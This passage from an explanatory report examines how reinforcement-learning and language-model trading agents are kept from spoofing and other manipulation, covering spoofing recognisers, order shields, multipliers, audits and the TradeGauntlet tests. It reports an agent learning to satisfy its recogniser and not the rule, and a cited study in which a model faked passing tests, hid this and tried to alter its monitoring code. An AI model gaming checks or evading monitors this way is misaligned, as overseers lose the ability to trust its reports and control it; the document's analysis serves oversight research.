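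Another option is to define manipulation by the harm it causes, as Azzutti (2024) favours in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*. He considers building a "deterrence formula" into an agent's objective, but argues that the current prohibitions are too vague for this because a programmer needs objective, measurable limits. In a simulation, one can run the same day with and without the agent and compare the results, but a real trading day cannot be rerun. Honest trading also moves prices, as the pension fund's purchase of 12,000 shares would.

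Even with a perfect definition, the penalty must be large enough. If the agent gains 10 from a breach and the recogniser catches half of all breaches, a penalty of F averages 0.5 × F per breach, so it deters the agent only if F exceeds 20. In general, F must exceed the gain divided by the probability of recognition. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, modelled an investor who weighs the gain from spoofing against a regulator's fine, and found that the investor spoofs less as the fine rises. Cartea (2020) told a seminar in Oxford that if the expected fine is large enough, the best strategy is not to spoof at all.

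Very large penalties can also deter honest trades, because recognisers flag some of those by mistake. Say the recogniser flags 5% of honest trades, each worth 2 to the agent. A penalty of 21 takes an average of 1.05 from each, so they remain worth making. If the recogniser caught only a tenth of breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter them. That would take an average of more than 5 from each honest trade, and the agent would stop making those too.

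Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. A penalty of 2,000 applied to one breach in 100 averages 20 per breach, the same as a penalty of 40 applied to half of them. But the agent may commit dozens of profitable breaches before it incurs the larger penalty, and each one reinforces the habit. Azzutti describes research in which human offenders, for psychological reasons, also respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

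### What the recogniser changed

In the method Byrd calls reward shaping, he multiplied the agent's reward for a profitable trade by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the recogniser's score for the agent's last twenty actions. The penalty therefore rises with the score instead of being fixed. A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9, for example, counts as $100.

His other method, action reranking, changes how the agent chooses actions and leaves the reward unchanged. The agent normally picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its estimate for that action, so it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Byrd multiplied each Q by 1 − Θ, where Θ is the recogniser's score for the agent's recent record as if it had already taken the action. If two actions have estimates of 3 and 1, the agent normally chooses the first 88% of the time. If the recogniser scores the first at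 0.9 and the second at 0, the agent chooses the first only 33% of the time. This is not a hard limit, because the agent can still take the suspicious action.

The table gives Byrd's averages. The last column covers the fast traders other than the one closest to the exchange.

| Agent | Daily profit | Recogniser's score | Daily result per fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
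| Hand-written spoofing policy | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with no guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Reward shaping cut the agent's daily profit by $41,777, or 68%, and action reranking cut it by $39,893, or 65%. These figures depend heavily on the baseline, which was the $61,764 a day earned by an unguided agent with waiting orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, the unguided agent earned almost twice as much. Much of the lost profit came from spoofing, and an owner has no right to keep that money. Both methods also eliminated the unguided agent's occasional enormous losses, which are not visible in the average profits. Those losses probably occurred when its misleading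 orders filled by accident.

An average score of 0.072 could mean that the recogniser gave everything the agent did a low score, or that it gave about 7% of it a score of 1 and the rest 0. Byrd did not count breaches separately, so the experiment does not directly measure how often the agent spoofed before or after.

### Satisfying the recogniser instead of the rule

The method's main weakness is that it rewards the agent for a low score, which the agent can get without trading honestly. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the recogniser detects. He also used the same recogniser to guide the agent and to judge the result, so the evaluation would miss any spoofing that the recogniser missed in training.

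His results give some reason for suspicion, because reward shaping should not have been enough to make honest trading more attractive than spoofing. If the recogniser scored every trade by the hand-written spoofing policy at 0.842, the policy would still keep about $7,700 of its daily reward, far more than the honest policy's $517. Honest trading would earn more only if the score exceeded roughly 0.99. The agent seems instead to have found trades that were very profitable and unlikely to get a high score from the recogniser.

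The fast traders' losses also seem too large for an honest market. Each lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day when the agent had guidance, compared with less than $1,800 when it could not cancel orders. The guided agents were less disruptive than the unguided one, as Byrd says, but traders who rely on the order book still lost nearly fifty times as much as they did with an agent that could not spoof. There may be an innocent explanation, since a large order changes how the book looks even if it is placed to be filled. The recogniser cannot help determine whether the agent was spoofing, because it ignores order sizes and prices.

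Byrd's answer is to use several recognisers together, so that a trick has to fool all of them. This should help if the recognisers rely on different evidence. Keeping at least one recogniser out of training and using it only for testing would help more.

Better recognisers are also possible. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) studies how to detect spoofing in real time on cryptocurrency exchanges. It takes account of the size of each new order and its distance from the best price, information that Byrd's recogniser lacks. But a better recogniser also gives the agent more detailed information about what it must evade. Byrd describes earlier work by Wang and Wellman in which one network learned to disguise spoofing as market making while another learned to detect the disguised spoofing.

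Some misconduct, such as a misleading post, may leave no trace in an agent's orders, so a recogniser that reads only orders would miss it. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) considers agents that use language models and might influence what other investors believe.

The most reliable way to prevent spoofing is to remove an action it requires. Byrd's learner that could not cancel orders had a score of practically zero, and its owner could explain that score without a recogniser, because spoofing requires cancelling orders. The learner made a profit on 95% of days, but only $405 on average, and a market maker that could never withdraw its prices would probably not survive. Order checks, covered in a later section, are a less drastic measure that blocks particular orders.

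### Whether the lesson lasts

Even if the guidance stops the agent from spoofing, the effect may not last. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), from the regulator AFM, warns that integrity constraints in an algorithm's objective may not eliminate harmful behaviour, and that later training can weaken them.

Byrd's agent shows how the weakening could happen. Each new experience moves its estimate of an action's value at least a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Suppose reward shaping has taught it that a suspicious trade is worth 100, when the actual profit is 1,000. If the owner resumes training without the recogniser, the estimate will reach about 690 after ten such trades. Freezing the policy would prevent this. With action reranking, the agent has learned from its full profits all along, so it still has an incentive to spoof, and switching off the recogniser removes the protection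 immediately.

The AFM's evidence on lasting compliance comes largely from language models. In one Anthropic study it describes, a model earned rewards for completing programming tasks. The model learned to end programs early so that the tests appeared to succeed, then began to hide its behavior and tried to alter the code monitoring it. A trading agent with a small table of estimates could not do that, but the AFM expects firms to use more capable models. It therefore wants firms to show that their constraints still work after retraining, and tells regulators not to rely on built-in constraints without monitoring how the models trade.

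## An execution agent with hard limits on its orders

Retraining can weaken constraints that an agent has learned, but it doesn't weaken a hard limit, because separate software enforces it. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, tested an execution agent with hard limits in a simulated market. The agent broke none of them, and its trading costs were almost as low as those of an agent that was free to break them. However, even the free agent rarely exceeded the limits, so enforcing them could add little to trading costs.

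### Three components and three limits

The agent has to sell 100,000 shares of one company on two exchanges over a 390-minute trading day. A planner splits the order evenly over the day, about 256 shares a minute, and suggests a fixed division between the exchanges. The execution agent can depart from this plan. Every minute, it chooses how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price it will accept there. Borjigin and He trained the agent, a neural network, over 4,000 simulated days with proximal policy optimisation, a common method that keeps each change to the policy small.

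A separate compliance agent enforces the limits, mainly through a shield, which is a set of fixed checks that can alter an order on its way to an exchange. The compliance agent could also stop all trading if a software fault let a breach past the shield. After the market closes, it reports whether the execution agent stayed within the limits.

One limit caps the agent's sales at 10% of an exchange's volume in each minute. Another forbids it from offering to sell at more than 0.5% below the highest bid. This price limit moves with the market, so it restricts each order but not the day's total loss. If the agent's sales pushed the highest bid down by 0.5% every minute, the price could fall by almost 5% in ten minutes without a breach.

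The system also forbids self-matches, but the simulations did not test this limit because an agent that only sells cannot trade with itself. For a firm that also buys, Borjigin and He would keep a list of all its live orders. If the firm was offering shares at $100 on one exchange and then bid $101 on another, the shield would cancel the offer or block the bid.

### How the shield changes an order

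*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shielding to reinforcement learning. Its shield either masks unsafe actions or replaces them with any safe one. Borjigin and He use projection, which picks the nearest safe action. They credit this idea to Dalal and others (2018).

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, give the general formula. If the agent proposes action a, the shield carries out

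a* = the permitted action a′ that minimises ½‖a′ − a‖²,

where ‖a′ − a‖ is the straight-line distance between the two actions. Borjigin and He's limits apply to each number separately, so their shield needs only two comparisons for each exchange:

v* = min(v, αV) and p* = max(p, (1 − β)P).

Here v is the number of shares the agent proposes to sell and p is the lowest price it would accept. V is the exchange's volume for the minute, P is the best bid, α is 0.10 and β is 0.005.

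Suppose V is 6,000 shares, P is $50.00, and the agent proposes to sell 900 shares for at least $49.50 each. The cap is 600 shares and the lowest permitted price is $49.75, so the shield sends an order for 600 shares at $49.75. The other 300 shares stay in the agent's inventory. If the agent had proposed 500 shares at $49.90, the shield would have sent the order unchanged.

The nearest permitted order is less obvious when one limit covers both exchanges. If the agent proposes to sell 900 shares on one and 300 on the other under a joint cap of 1,000, Borjigin and He would shrink both orders in proportion, to 750 and 250, but the nearest permitted pair is 800 and 200. Neither pair is necessarily the cheapest, because distance in shares doesn't account for how much each exchange's price would move.

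The shield also has to estimate V, since the minute is not over when it checks the order. If it estimates a volume of 6,000 and allows 600 shares, but only 4,000 trade, the agent will have sold 15% of the volume. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is, although the highest percentage of volume reported for the shielded agent was 9.8%.

### What the agent learns from a replaced order

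Replacing the agent's orders can interfere with its training. If the cap is 600 shares, proposals to sell 700 and 5,000 both become sales of 600 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 700 was closer to the cap. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and show that it can remove the information that would guide the agent back towards permitted actions.

A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Borjigin and He deduct $0.005 times the size of each attempted breach, even though the shield prevents the breach. If they measure size in shares, the proposal of 700 costs the agent $0.50 and the proposal of 5,000 costs it $22, so the agent now does better with a smaller excess.

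Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties based on the squared size of the correction in four simulated tasks. With one of their two training methods, the penalties greatly improved results in balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved them in managing a building's energy. They made results slightly worse in steering around obstacles, where the best route runs close to the forbidden area. An execution agent may face a similar problem, because its best order in a busy minute could be exactly at the cap.

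The designer must also decide which action gets credit for the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the action the shield carried out, not only from the one the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues considered punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward that its replacement earned. Either way, the trained agent may still propose forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

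Giving the agent a list of permitted actions in advance avoids the problem, but not every training method can use such a list. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that correcting actions afterwards works with any method but may bias what the agent learns.

### Letting training set the penalty

Borjigin and He chose the size of their penalty by hand. A multiplier, written λ, lets training find it. With reward R, cost C and budget d, the agent maximises

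E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),

so λ is the price it pays for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the program adjusts this price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where Ĉ is the average cost it observed and η determines how fast λ changes. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the agent has ten chances a day to profit by exceeding its cap, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $10. The budget is two breaches a day and η is 0.5. At first λ is 0 and the agent commits all ten breaches, eight too many, so λ rises to 4. The next day only the six breaches worth more than $4 are still profitable, and λ rises to 6. It then rises to 7, 7.5 and finally 8, where only the $9 and $10 breaches are still profitable and the agent is on budget.

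This assumes that the agent adapts immediately. If it responds to changes in λ a day late, λ climbs to 10, and the agent commits no breaches on the fifth and sixth days, although it is allowed two. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a delayed multiplier penalises too little and then too much. The paper adds a second penalty that responds to breaches immediately. Other researchers borrow methods from the engineering of thermostats and similar controllers. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), multipliers swing much less if they also respond to the current excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the disturbances that push the constrained quantity off target.

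Even a steady multiplier doesn't replace a shield. In the example without a lag, the agent commits 26 breaches in five days before λ reaches 8, then commits two a day because the budget allows them. A trader whose client or regulator tolerates no breaches needs a shield to block the order itself.

Borjigin and He switched the shield off halfway through some simulated days. In one run, a burst of trading followed, and the agent sold about 20% of a minute's volume, twice the cap. The fixed penalties used in training had discouraged large orders but had not made the agent keep to the 10% cap when it could gain by exceeding it.

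A shield can also enforce a budget during training. The shield in *ProSh* (2025) adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions before the agent draws one, so that exploration stays within the budget. The shield relies on a learned estimate of future costs, and its guarantee loosens by γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the error in the estimate and γ is the discount factor for later costs. If γ is 0.99 and Δ is 0.1, the agent can exceed the budget by up to 9.9.

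### The shadow price of a limit

A small example shows what a cap costs. A buyer needs to buy 12 lots over two periods. Buying x lots in the first period costs x², and buying y lots in the second costs 3y². The cheapest split is 9 lots in the first period and 3 in the second, for a total of 81 + 27 = 108. At that split, the marginal cost is 18 per lot in both periods, so moving purchases between them saves nothing.

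Now suppose a cap applies to each period:

| Cap per period | Purchases | Total cost | Cost of the cap | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 9 and 3 | 108 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 and 4 | 112 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 and 5 | 124 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 and 6 | 144 | 36 | 24 |

The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the total cost would fall if the owner loosened the limit slightly. With a cap of 8, buying slightly more would cost 16 per lot in the first period and 24 per lot in the second. Moving purchases to the first period would therefore save 8 per lot, which is the shadow price. For any cap k from 6 to 9, the cost of the cap is 4(9 − k)² and the shadow price is 8(9 − k). Tightening the cap from 9 to 8 costs only 4, but tightening it from 7 to 6 costs 20 and leaves the buyer a single possible schedule, so an owner who tests only a loose cap learns little about the cost of a tighter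 one.

The shadow price is also the value to which a well-behaved multiplier converges. If the owner removes the cap and charges the buyer 8 for each lot bought in the first period, the buyer will still buy 8 lots in the first period and 4 in the second. But that charge is right only for these costs. If the cost of buying in the second period rises from 3y² to 5y², a buyer facing the same charge will buy 9 lots in the first period, while a shield would still limit it to 8.

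### What the limits cost in simulation

Borjigin and He tested their agent in ABIDES, a market simulator that Byrd helped to develop. The simulated market had two market makers, 1,000 traders placing random orders, 100 investors trading on fair value and ten following price trends. They ran each strategy on the same 100 days, which the agent had not seen in training.

They measured cost in basis points (hundredths of a percent) as implementation shortfall, the gap between the average selling price and the price at the start. On an order worth $5 million, one basis point is $500. The comparison included an agent with similar training, including the penalties, but no shield. TWAP sells equal amounts every minute. VWAP sells more when the market is busier, and it had an advantage because it was given the day's volume pattern in advance.

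| Strategy | Average cost (basis points) | Standard deviation | Highest share of a minute's volume | Reported breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Learner without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| VWAP | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| TWAP | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Sell everything at once | 5.50 | 4.5 | about 100% | 0 |

Breaches are completed violations of the volume or price limit. The zero in the last row must be a mistake or an omission, because a strategy that makes up almost all of a minute's volume exceeds a 10% cap.

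The shield cost 0.10 basis points on average, or $50 on the $5 million order. Borjigin and He call the cost of compliance negligible because the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.3). But a p-value of 0.3 over 100 paired days is compatible with a true cost of up to about 0.3 basis points, the shielded agent's entire lead over VWAP. Their margins of error are also puzzling, because they report ±0.10 for the shielded agent's average, while a standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days normally gives about ±0.35.

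A low cost is plausible here because the learner without a shield exceeded a limit in fewer than two of its 390 minutes a day. The shield still made results more consistent, and Borjigin and He found that it reduced costs on the worst days, when the unshielded learner's large orders had moved the price against it.

The limits mattered more in a thinner market. With half as many market makers and random traders, the shielded agent's cost rose to 3.1 basis points. The unshielded learner kept its cost to 3.0, often by taking 15–20% of the volume. In another test, Borjigin and He increased the communication delay with the exchanges from 50 to 500 milliseconds. They write that the shielded agent still clearly beat the simple strategies, but its cost of about 2.55 was higher than VWAP's 2.4. It still broke no limits, although a shield using old prices could in principle apply the price limit wrongly.

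Varying the cap produced a pattern much like the one in the two-period example. The agent's cost was 3.5 basis points with a 5% cap, 2.15 at 10%, 2.0 at 20%, 1.9 at 30% and 1.85 at 50%. Each extra percentage point saved an average of 0.27 basis points between 5% and 10%, but only 0.015 between 10% and 20%. The main test therefore used a cap just above the range where the shadow price rises steeply. The execution agent in *TT-DAC-PS* (2026) also has a cap on its share of trading at each step, and its owner would need to find where the steep rise begins in the market it trades.

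### What the cryptographic audit would prove

A firm might want to show a client that its agent stayed within the limits without revealing how it trades. Borjigin and He propose using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing the data. The agent's orders would be secret, and market prices and volumes would be public. The proof would show that the firm holds a list of orders that satisfies all three limits in every minute.

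The proof would not show that the list is complete or genuine. If the agent sold 900 shares in a minute when the cap was 600, the firm could enter 600 in the list and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the exchange would have to sign its own record of the firm's orders, and the proof would have to refer to that record. Borjigin and He mention committing to the trading data cryptographically as future work.

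The proof also does not cover rules outside the three limits. An agent that placed only small offers at permitted prices could pass the audit even if it cancelled them all to mislead other traders.

No such proof exists yet for this agent. Borjigin and He checked its trading records in the ordinary way and passed them to a mock verifier. They estimate that a real proof for one day of trading would take between a few seconds and a minute to generate. Such a proof would be more useful to a client who cannot demand the firm's orders than to a regulator that already can.

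### Whether limits help an agent learn

Limits might also help an agent learn, by removing bad options it would otherwise spend time trying. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents learned faster in most of their tests, which included steering a car and controlling a water tank. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the shield made no difference to performance.

Newer experiments support the idea under favourable conditions. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a small grid while avoiding a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. In a second grid with slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. These results are averages of only five runs. The shield was also built from an exact model of the grid, so part of the shielded agent's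 advantage was knowledge that the unshielded agent had to discover. A trading firm has no exact model of its competitors.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took most of that knowledge away. Their shield starts out knowing which situations can follow which, but it has to learn the probabilities from the agent's experience. In one of their five tasks, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it. Averaged over 100 runs, the results were:

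| Shield | Reward | Unsafe sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Knows the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learns the probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The two shields were about equally safe, so most of the difference in reward between them comes from not knowing which actions are safe. A cautious shield blocks unfamiliar actions as if they were dangerous, so the agent collects no data on them and the shield keeps blocking them. When Brorholt and colleagues updated the shield four times as often, the agent was never unsafe but its reward fell to −2.32.

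They partly avoid this problem by exempting the agent's occasional random actions from the shield. In two of the tasks, agents that had to explore within the shield missed better routes. An owner may accept this exemption in a simulator, but in a real market it would mean deliberately allowing some breaches.

A good starting policy seems to reduce how much performance an agent loses by being cautious. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) begins with a cautious policy and improves it. In a simulated balancing task, greater pessimism about safety kept the agent within its limits and lowered performance only slightly. The method also improved the performance of a real race car while keeping to the safety constraint.

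Shields can also help when rewards are rare. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that they make training sessions last longer. Borjigin and He would end a training day early after a serious breach such as a self-match, and the agent would learn nothing about the rest of that day. Blocking the order would let the day continue. They do not compare how quickly their agents learned with and without the shield, so their experiment does not show whether limits speed up learning in trading.

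### When no order satisfies every limit

A cap of 5 in the two-period example would make the task impossible, because the buyer could get only 10 of the 12 lots. Borjigin and He's agent could face the same problem. With a cap of 10%, it can sell 100,000 shares only if about a million trade that day. They did not simulate a day with too little volume. On such a day, their shield would still find a permitted order, since selling nothing breaks none of its three limits, but the agent would miss its deadline, which the shield does not check.

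The agent's response would then depend on its penalty of $0.001 for each unsold share. Selling costs 2.15 basis points on average, or about one cent on a $50 share, so an agent rewarded in dollars would do better to sell nothing. The agent completed its orders in the main test, so its reward probably uses a different scale, but a penalty that works on ordinary days could be badly wrong when volume falls sharply. A multiplier would not solve this, because if no policy can meet the budget, λ keeps rising until the penalty far outweighs the reward.

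Planning ahead prevents some of these conflicts. Alshiekh and colleagues used a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once its valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, letting in up to two litres a second. Their shield therefore blocks any attempt to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

The same method would help the pension fund's agent, which could reach the last minute with 2,000 shares to buy under a cap of 500 a minute. When q shares and n minutes remain, the shield should require the agent to buy at least q − 500(n − 1) shares in the current minute. If it has 1,900 shares to buy in four minutes, it must buy at least 400 in the first. A cap based on market volume is harder to plan for because future volume is unknown. The shield would have to assume low volume, so on many days it would force the agent to trade earlier than necessary.

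The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In another task, Brorholt and colleagues had an agent choose between two roads, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the more rewarding road, which was unsafe 40.1% of the time, while one that looked 100 steps ahead kept it on the safe road.

When no action is safe enough, the shield needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least unsafe actions, while Brorholt and colleagues allow any action whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best available. More data can also help. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small samples from a slippery version of Pac-Man left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the required probability of safety, but larger samples reduced the problem.

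These fallbacks compare actions on a single scale of risk. A volume cap and a client's deadline have no common scale until someone decides how many unsold shares justify exceeding the cap by one percentage point. Borjigin and He suggest either an emergency override that a person must approve or a cap that relaxes automatically. The override makes the person who approves it responsible for the breach, but they have to decide before the market closes. Automatic relaxation is faster, but an agent trained with it could learn to fall behind schedule because that would loosen the cap.

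## Language-model traders behind order checks

Borjigin and He trained their own agent, so they could prepare it to work behind a shield. A broker can't do this for a customer's own agent and can only check its orders as they arrive. Customers began bringing such agents to brokers in large numbers in 2026.

### Brokers that take orders from agents

Since May 2026, customers of the American broker Robinhood have been able to connect an AI agent of their choice to a dedicated account. More than 150,000 customers had opened one by 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026). That day, the company also announced its own agents, which can trade for a customer around the clock. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that users could choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

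These agents run on language models, so a customer can state the goal in an ordinary sentence. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* explains that the agent can place and cancel share orders, without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. The customer is responsible for the trades. Robinhood says in *Put institutional power to work* that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect.

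At the launch in May, Robinhood (2026) listed spending controls, limited account access and a way to disable an agent instantly. A connected agent can still read data from all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Disabling an agent helps only once the customer has noticed a problem, whereas an order check can block an order before it reaches the market. American rules, covered in the section on legal rules, already require brokers to have some checks of this kind.

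### Testing the checks in a simulated market

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests how order checks affect such agents, using 1,680 trading sessions in a simulated market. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other 240. Each session lasts twelve minutes. Once a minute, the model receives the order book, its open orders, its completed trades and the reason for any rejection, and replies with new orders. The model can react to a rejection, but its policy is frozen because its weights do not change.

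In half the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots (standard trading quantities) cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a market maker that could hold or owe at most 30 lots. Half the prompts contained only the task, and the rest added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

There were two order checks, one basic and one stricter. The basic check evaluates each order separately. It rejects any order for more than twice the market depth (roughly what other traders offer at the best price) and any order that would trade against the account's own. It also has a layer limit, which stops an account from having orders waiting at more than two prices on the same side. The stricter check adds a cap on the total quantity the account has waiting on one side, also set at twice the market depth. Both checks block new orders from an account that has cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders,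 provided it has at least 20 of them. Haiku traded under three conditions (no check, the basic check and the stricter check), while Sonnet traded only with no check and with the stricter check.

Nandi and colleagues kept three measurements apart. Detection is the share of sessions in which a surveillance rule raised an alert, either for a self-match or for one of three patterns that resemble spoofing. Cost is the trading that an honest agent loses, together with any false alerts against it. Prevention is harder to measure, because it requires knowing what an account gains by moving the price. They ran the same trader twice on the same market path, once in a market that reacts to the order book and once in a market that does not, and took the difference in final wealth:

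D = wealth in the reacting market − wealth in the unreacting market.

A positive D means the trader gains from the market's reactions. It does not show that the trader is manipulating the market, since one honest market maker in their tests had a D of 10.7, higher than most of the manipulative strategies. But comparing D with and without a check shows how much of that gain the check removes.

### What the checks changed

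All the alerts against the two models were for self-matches. A model can cause one through carelessness if it bids above its own offer to sell without first withdrawing that offer. The table gives the market-making results. The number of two-sided trades is the smaller of the lots bought and the lots sold, so a model that buys 25 and sells 18 scores 18.

| Model and prompt | Order check | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided trades (lots) |
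|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task alone | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task alone | Stricter | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, reminder | Stricter | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task alone | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task alone | Basic | 0 of 120 | 13.1 |
| Haiku, task alone | Stricter | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
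| Haiku, reminder | Basic | 0 of 120 | 10.4 |
| Haiku, reminder | Stricter | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Sonnet traded with itself in a third of its 30 market-making sessions when it was given only the task and no order check. The sessions used only 15 market paths, each run with and without price reactions, so the true rate could be quite different. FINRA generally treats isolated self-trades as genuine, but a broker with thousands of customers running the same model would soon see enough of them to look like a pattern.

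The stricter check eliminated Sonnet's self-matches and reduced its two-sided trades by 3.2 lots, or about 15%, averaged over the two prompts. In the table, the reduction is about 21% with the task alone and 8% with the reminder. It may have been smaller with the reminder because the reminder had already made Sonnet trade more cautiously.

Most of the loss seems to have come from the layer limit, which has nothing to do with self-matches. Of the 89 orders that the check rejected, 63 broke this limit, because Sonnet tended to quote at several prices. Another 16 would have been self-matches, and only 9 exceeded the cap on total quantity. These counts don't show how much trading each rule prevented, since a rejected order might never have filled. A session with self-match prevention alone would have shown that rule's effect, but Nandi and colleagues did not run one. A broker could quite possibly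 prevent every self-match with a loss far below 15%.

The reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate by 11 percentage points on average, with no detectable change in its trades. That average understates the effect, because half of the sessions had the check switched on and so had no self-matches to reduce. Without the check, the number of sessions with a self-match fell from 10 to 2. Haiku rarely self-matched even without the reminder, so there was little to improve, and the reminder reduced its two-sided trades by 2.8 lots, or about a fifth.

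Haiku's replies also became less reliable. In market making, 45 of its 360 sessions with the reminder contained a reply that the simulator could not read, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues left these sessions out of their comparison of trades, so the reminder may have reduced trading by more than 2.8 lots. These effects would have been hard to predict from the wording of one harmless sentence. The whole experiment cost $18.60 in model fees, so a broker could afford to repeat it for every model and prompt it supports.

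Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task. This is weak evidence of good conduct, because the surveillance rules flag an account only if it trades on both sides of the market, and the task was just to buy. The stricter check lowered Haiku's completed share of the order by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 60%. Sonnet bought nearly the whole order.

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design trading schedules that would evade the surveillance rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. Yet the same model had self-matched in 10 of its 30 unchecked market-making sessions when given only the task. A model that refuses to help with evasion can therefore still break a rule by mistake, which a test that only asks it to misbehave would miss.

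### Zero alerts by construction

With the stricter check on, Sonnet and Haiku had no alerts. The check rejects every order that would trade against the account's own orders, so self-matches can't happen and the surveillance rule for self-matches has nothing to detect. The lack of alerts is therefore not evidence that the check made the models behave better, or even that their behavior passed a meaningful surveillance test.

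The same is true of the rule that flags large total quantities, though showing this takes a short proof. Suppose the check admits an order only if the account's total waiting quantity on that side, including the new order, is at most m times the current market depth. The surveillance rule applies to a group of orders when the account trades on the other side. It raises an alert if the group's unfilled quantity is at least k times d, where d is the greatest market depth at which the account placed any of those orders. If m is less than k, the rule never raises an alert.

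When the last order in the group passes the check, the total quantity waiting is at most m times the current depth, and therefore at most m × d. After that, the quantity in the group cannot rise, because no more orders join and existing orders can fill or be cancelled but cannot grow. When the account trades on the other side, the unfilled quantity is therefore still at most m × d, which is less than k × d, so there is no alert.

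In the experiment, m was 2 and k was 3. With a constant depth of 10 lots, the account could never have more than 20 lots waiting, and the alert required 30. Nandi and colleagues confirmed this with a script written to set off the alert, which it did on all 40 market paths without the check and on none with it. Switching off the surveillance rule for the second set of runs would not have changed the result.

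Zero alerts are then evidence about the check, not about the agent. An owner who loosened the cap from 2 to 4 because there were no alerts could be surprised, since the agent may have been trying to exceed the cap all along. The number of rejected orders is more informative. Sonnet's 16 rejected self-matches show that it kept making the same mistake while the check was in place. But this number can count one mistake several times, because a model that is told why its order was rejected may try again.

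A tester could also apply the surveillance rules to the orders an agent proposes, before the check alters the record, or run some simulated sessions without the check. Zero alerts would then be real evidence, and its strength would depend on the number of sessions, as discussed in the section on widening limits.

### False alerts on honest traders

Surveillance rules can also miss manipulation. Nandi and colleagues ran automated searches and found strategies that gained from moving prices without triggering any of the rules. They then trained a detector on manipulative and honest sessions. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the strategies the searches had found, but it had trained on strategies of the same general kind, so it may do worse on others.

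The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, honest market maker that often replaced its quotes. It flagged none of the 400 sessions of four other honest traders. Nandi and colleagues had set the threshold so that at most 5% of honest training sessions would raise an alert, and the overall rate on honest test sessions was 3%. The detector would therefore look good in almost any summary, even though one type of customer would trigger an alert in about one session out of seven.

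False alerts become more of a burden when manipulation is rare. If 100 of 10,000 sessions by traders like the large market maker are manipulative, a detector that catches all 100 and flags 15% of the honest sessions raises 1,485 false alerts, so only about 6% of its alerts are correct. Somebody has to read every alert, and if the broker suspends an account whenever it gets one, the honest market maker also loses the trading it would have done. Combining the detector with the other surveillance rules raised false alerts to 23 in 100 honest sessions without catching any more manipulation.

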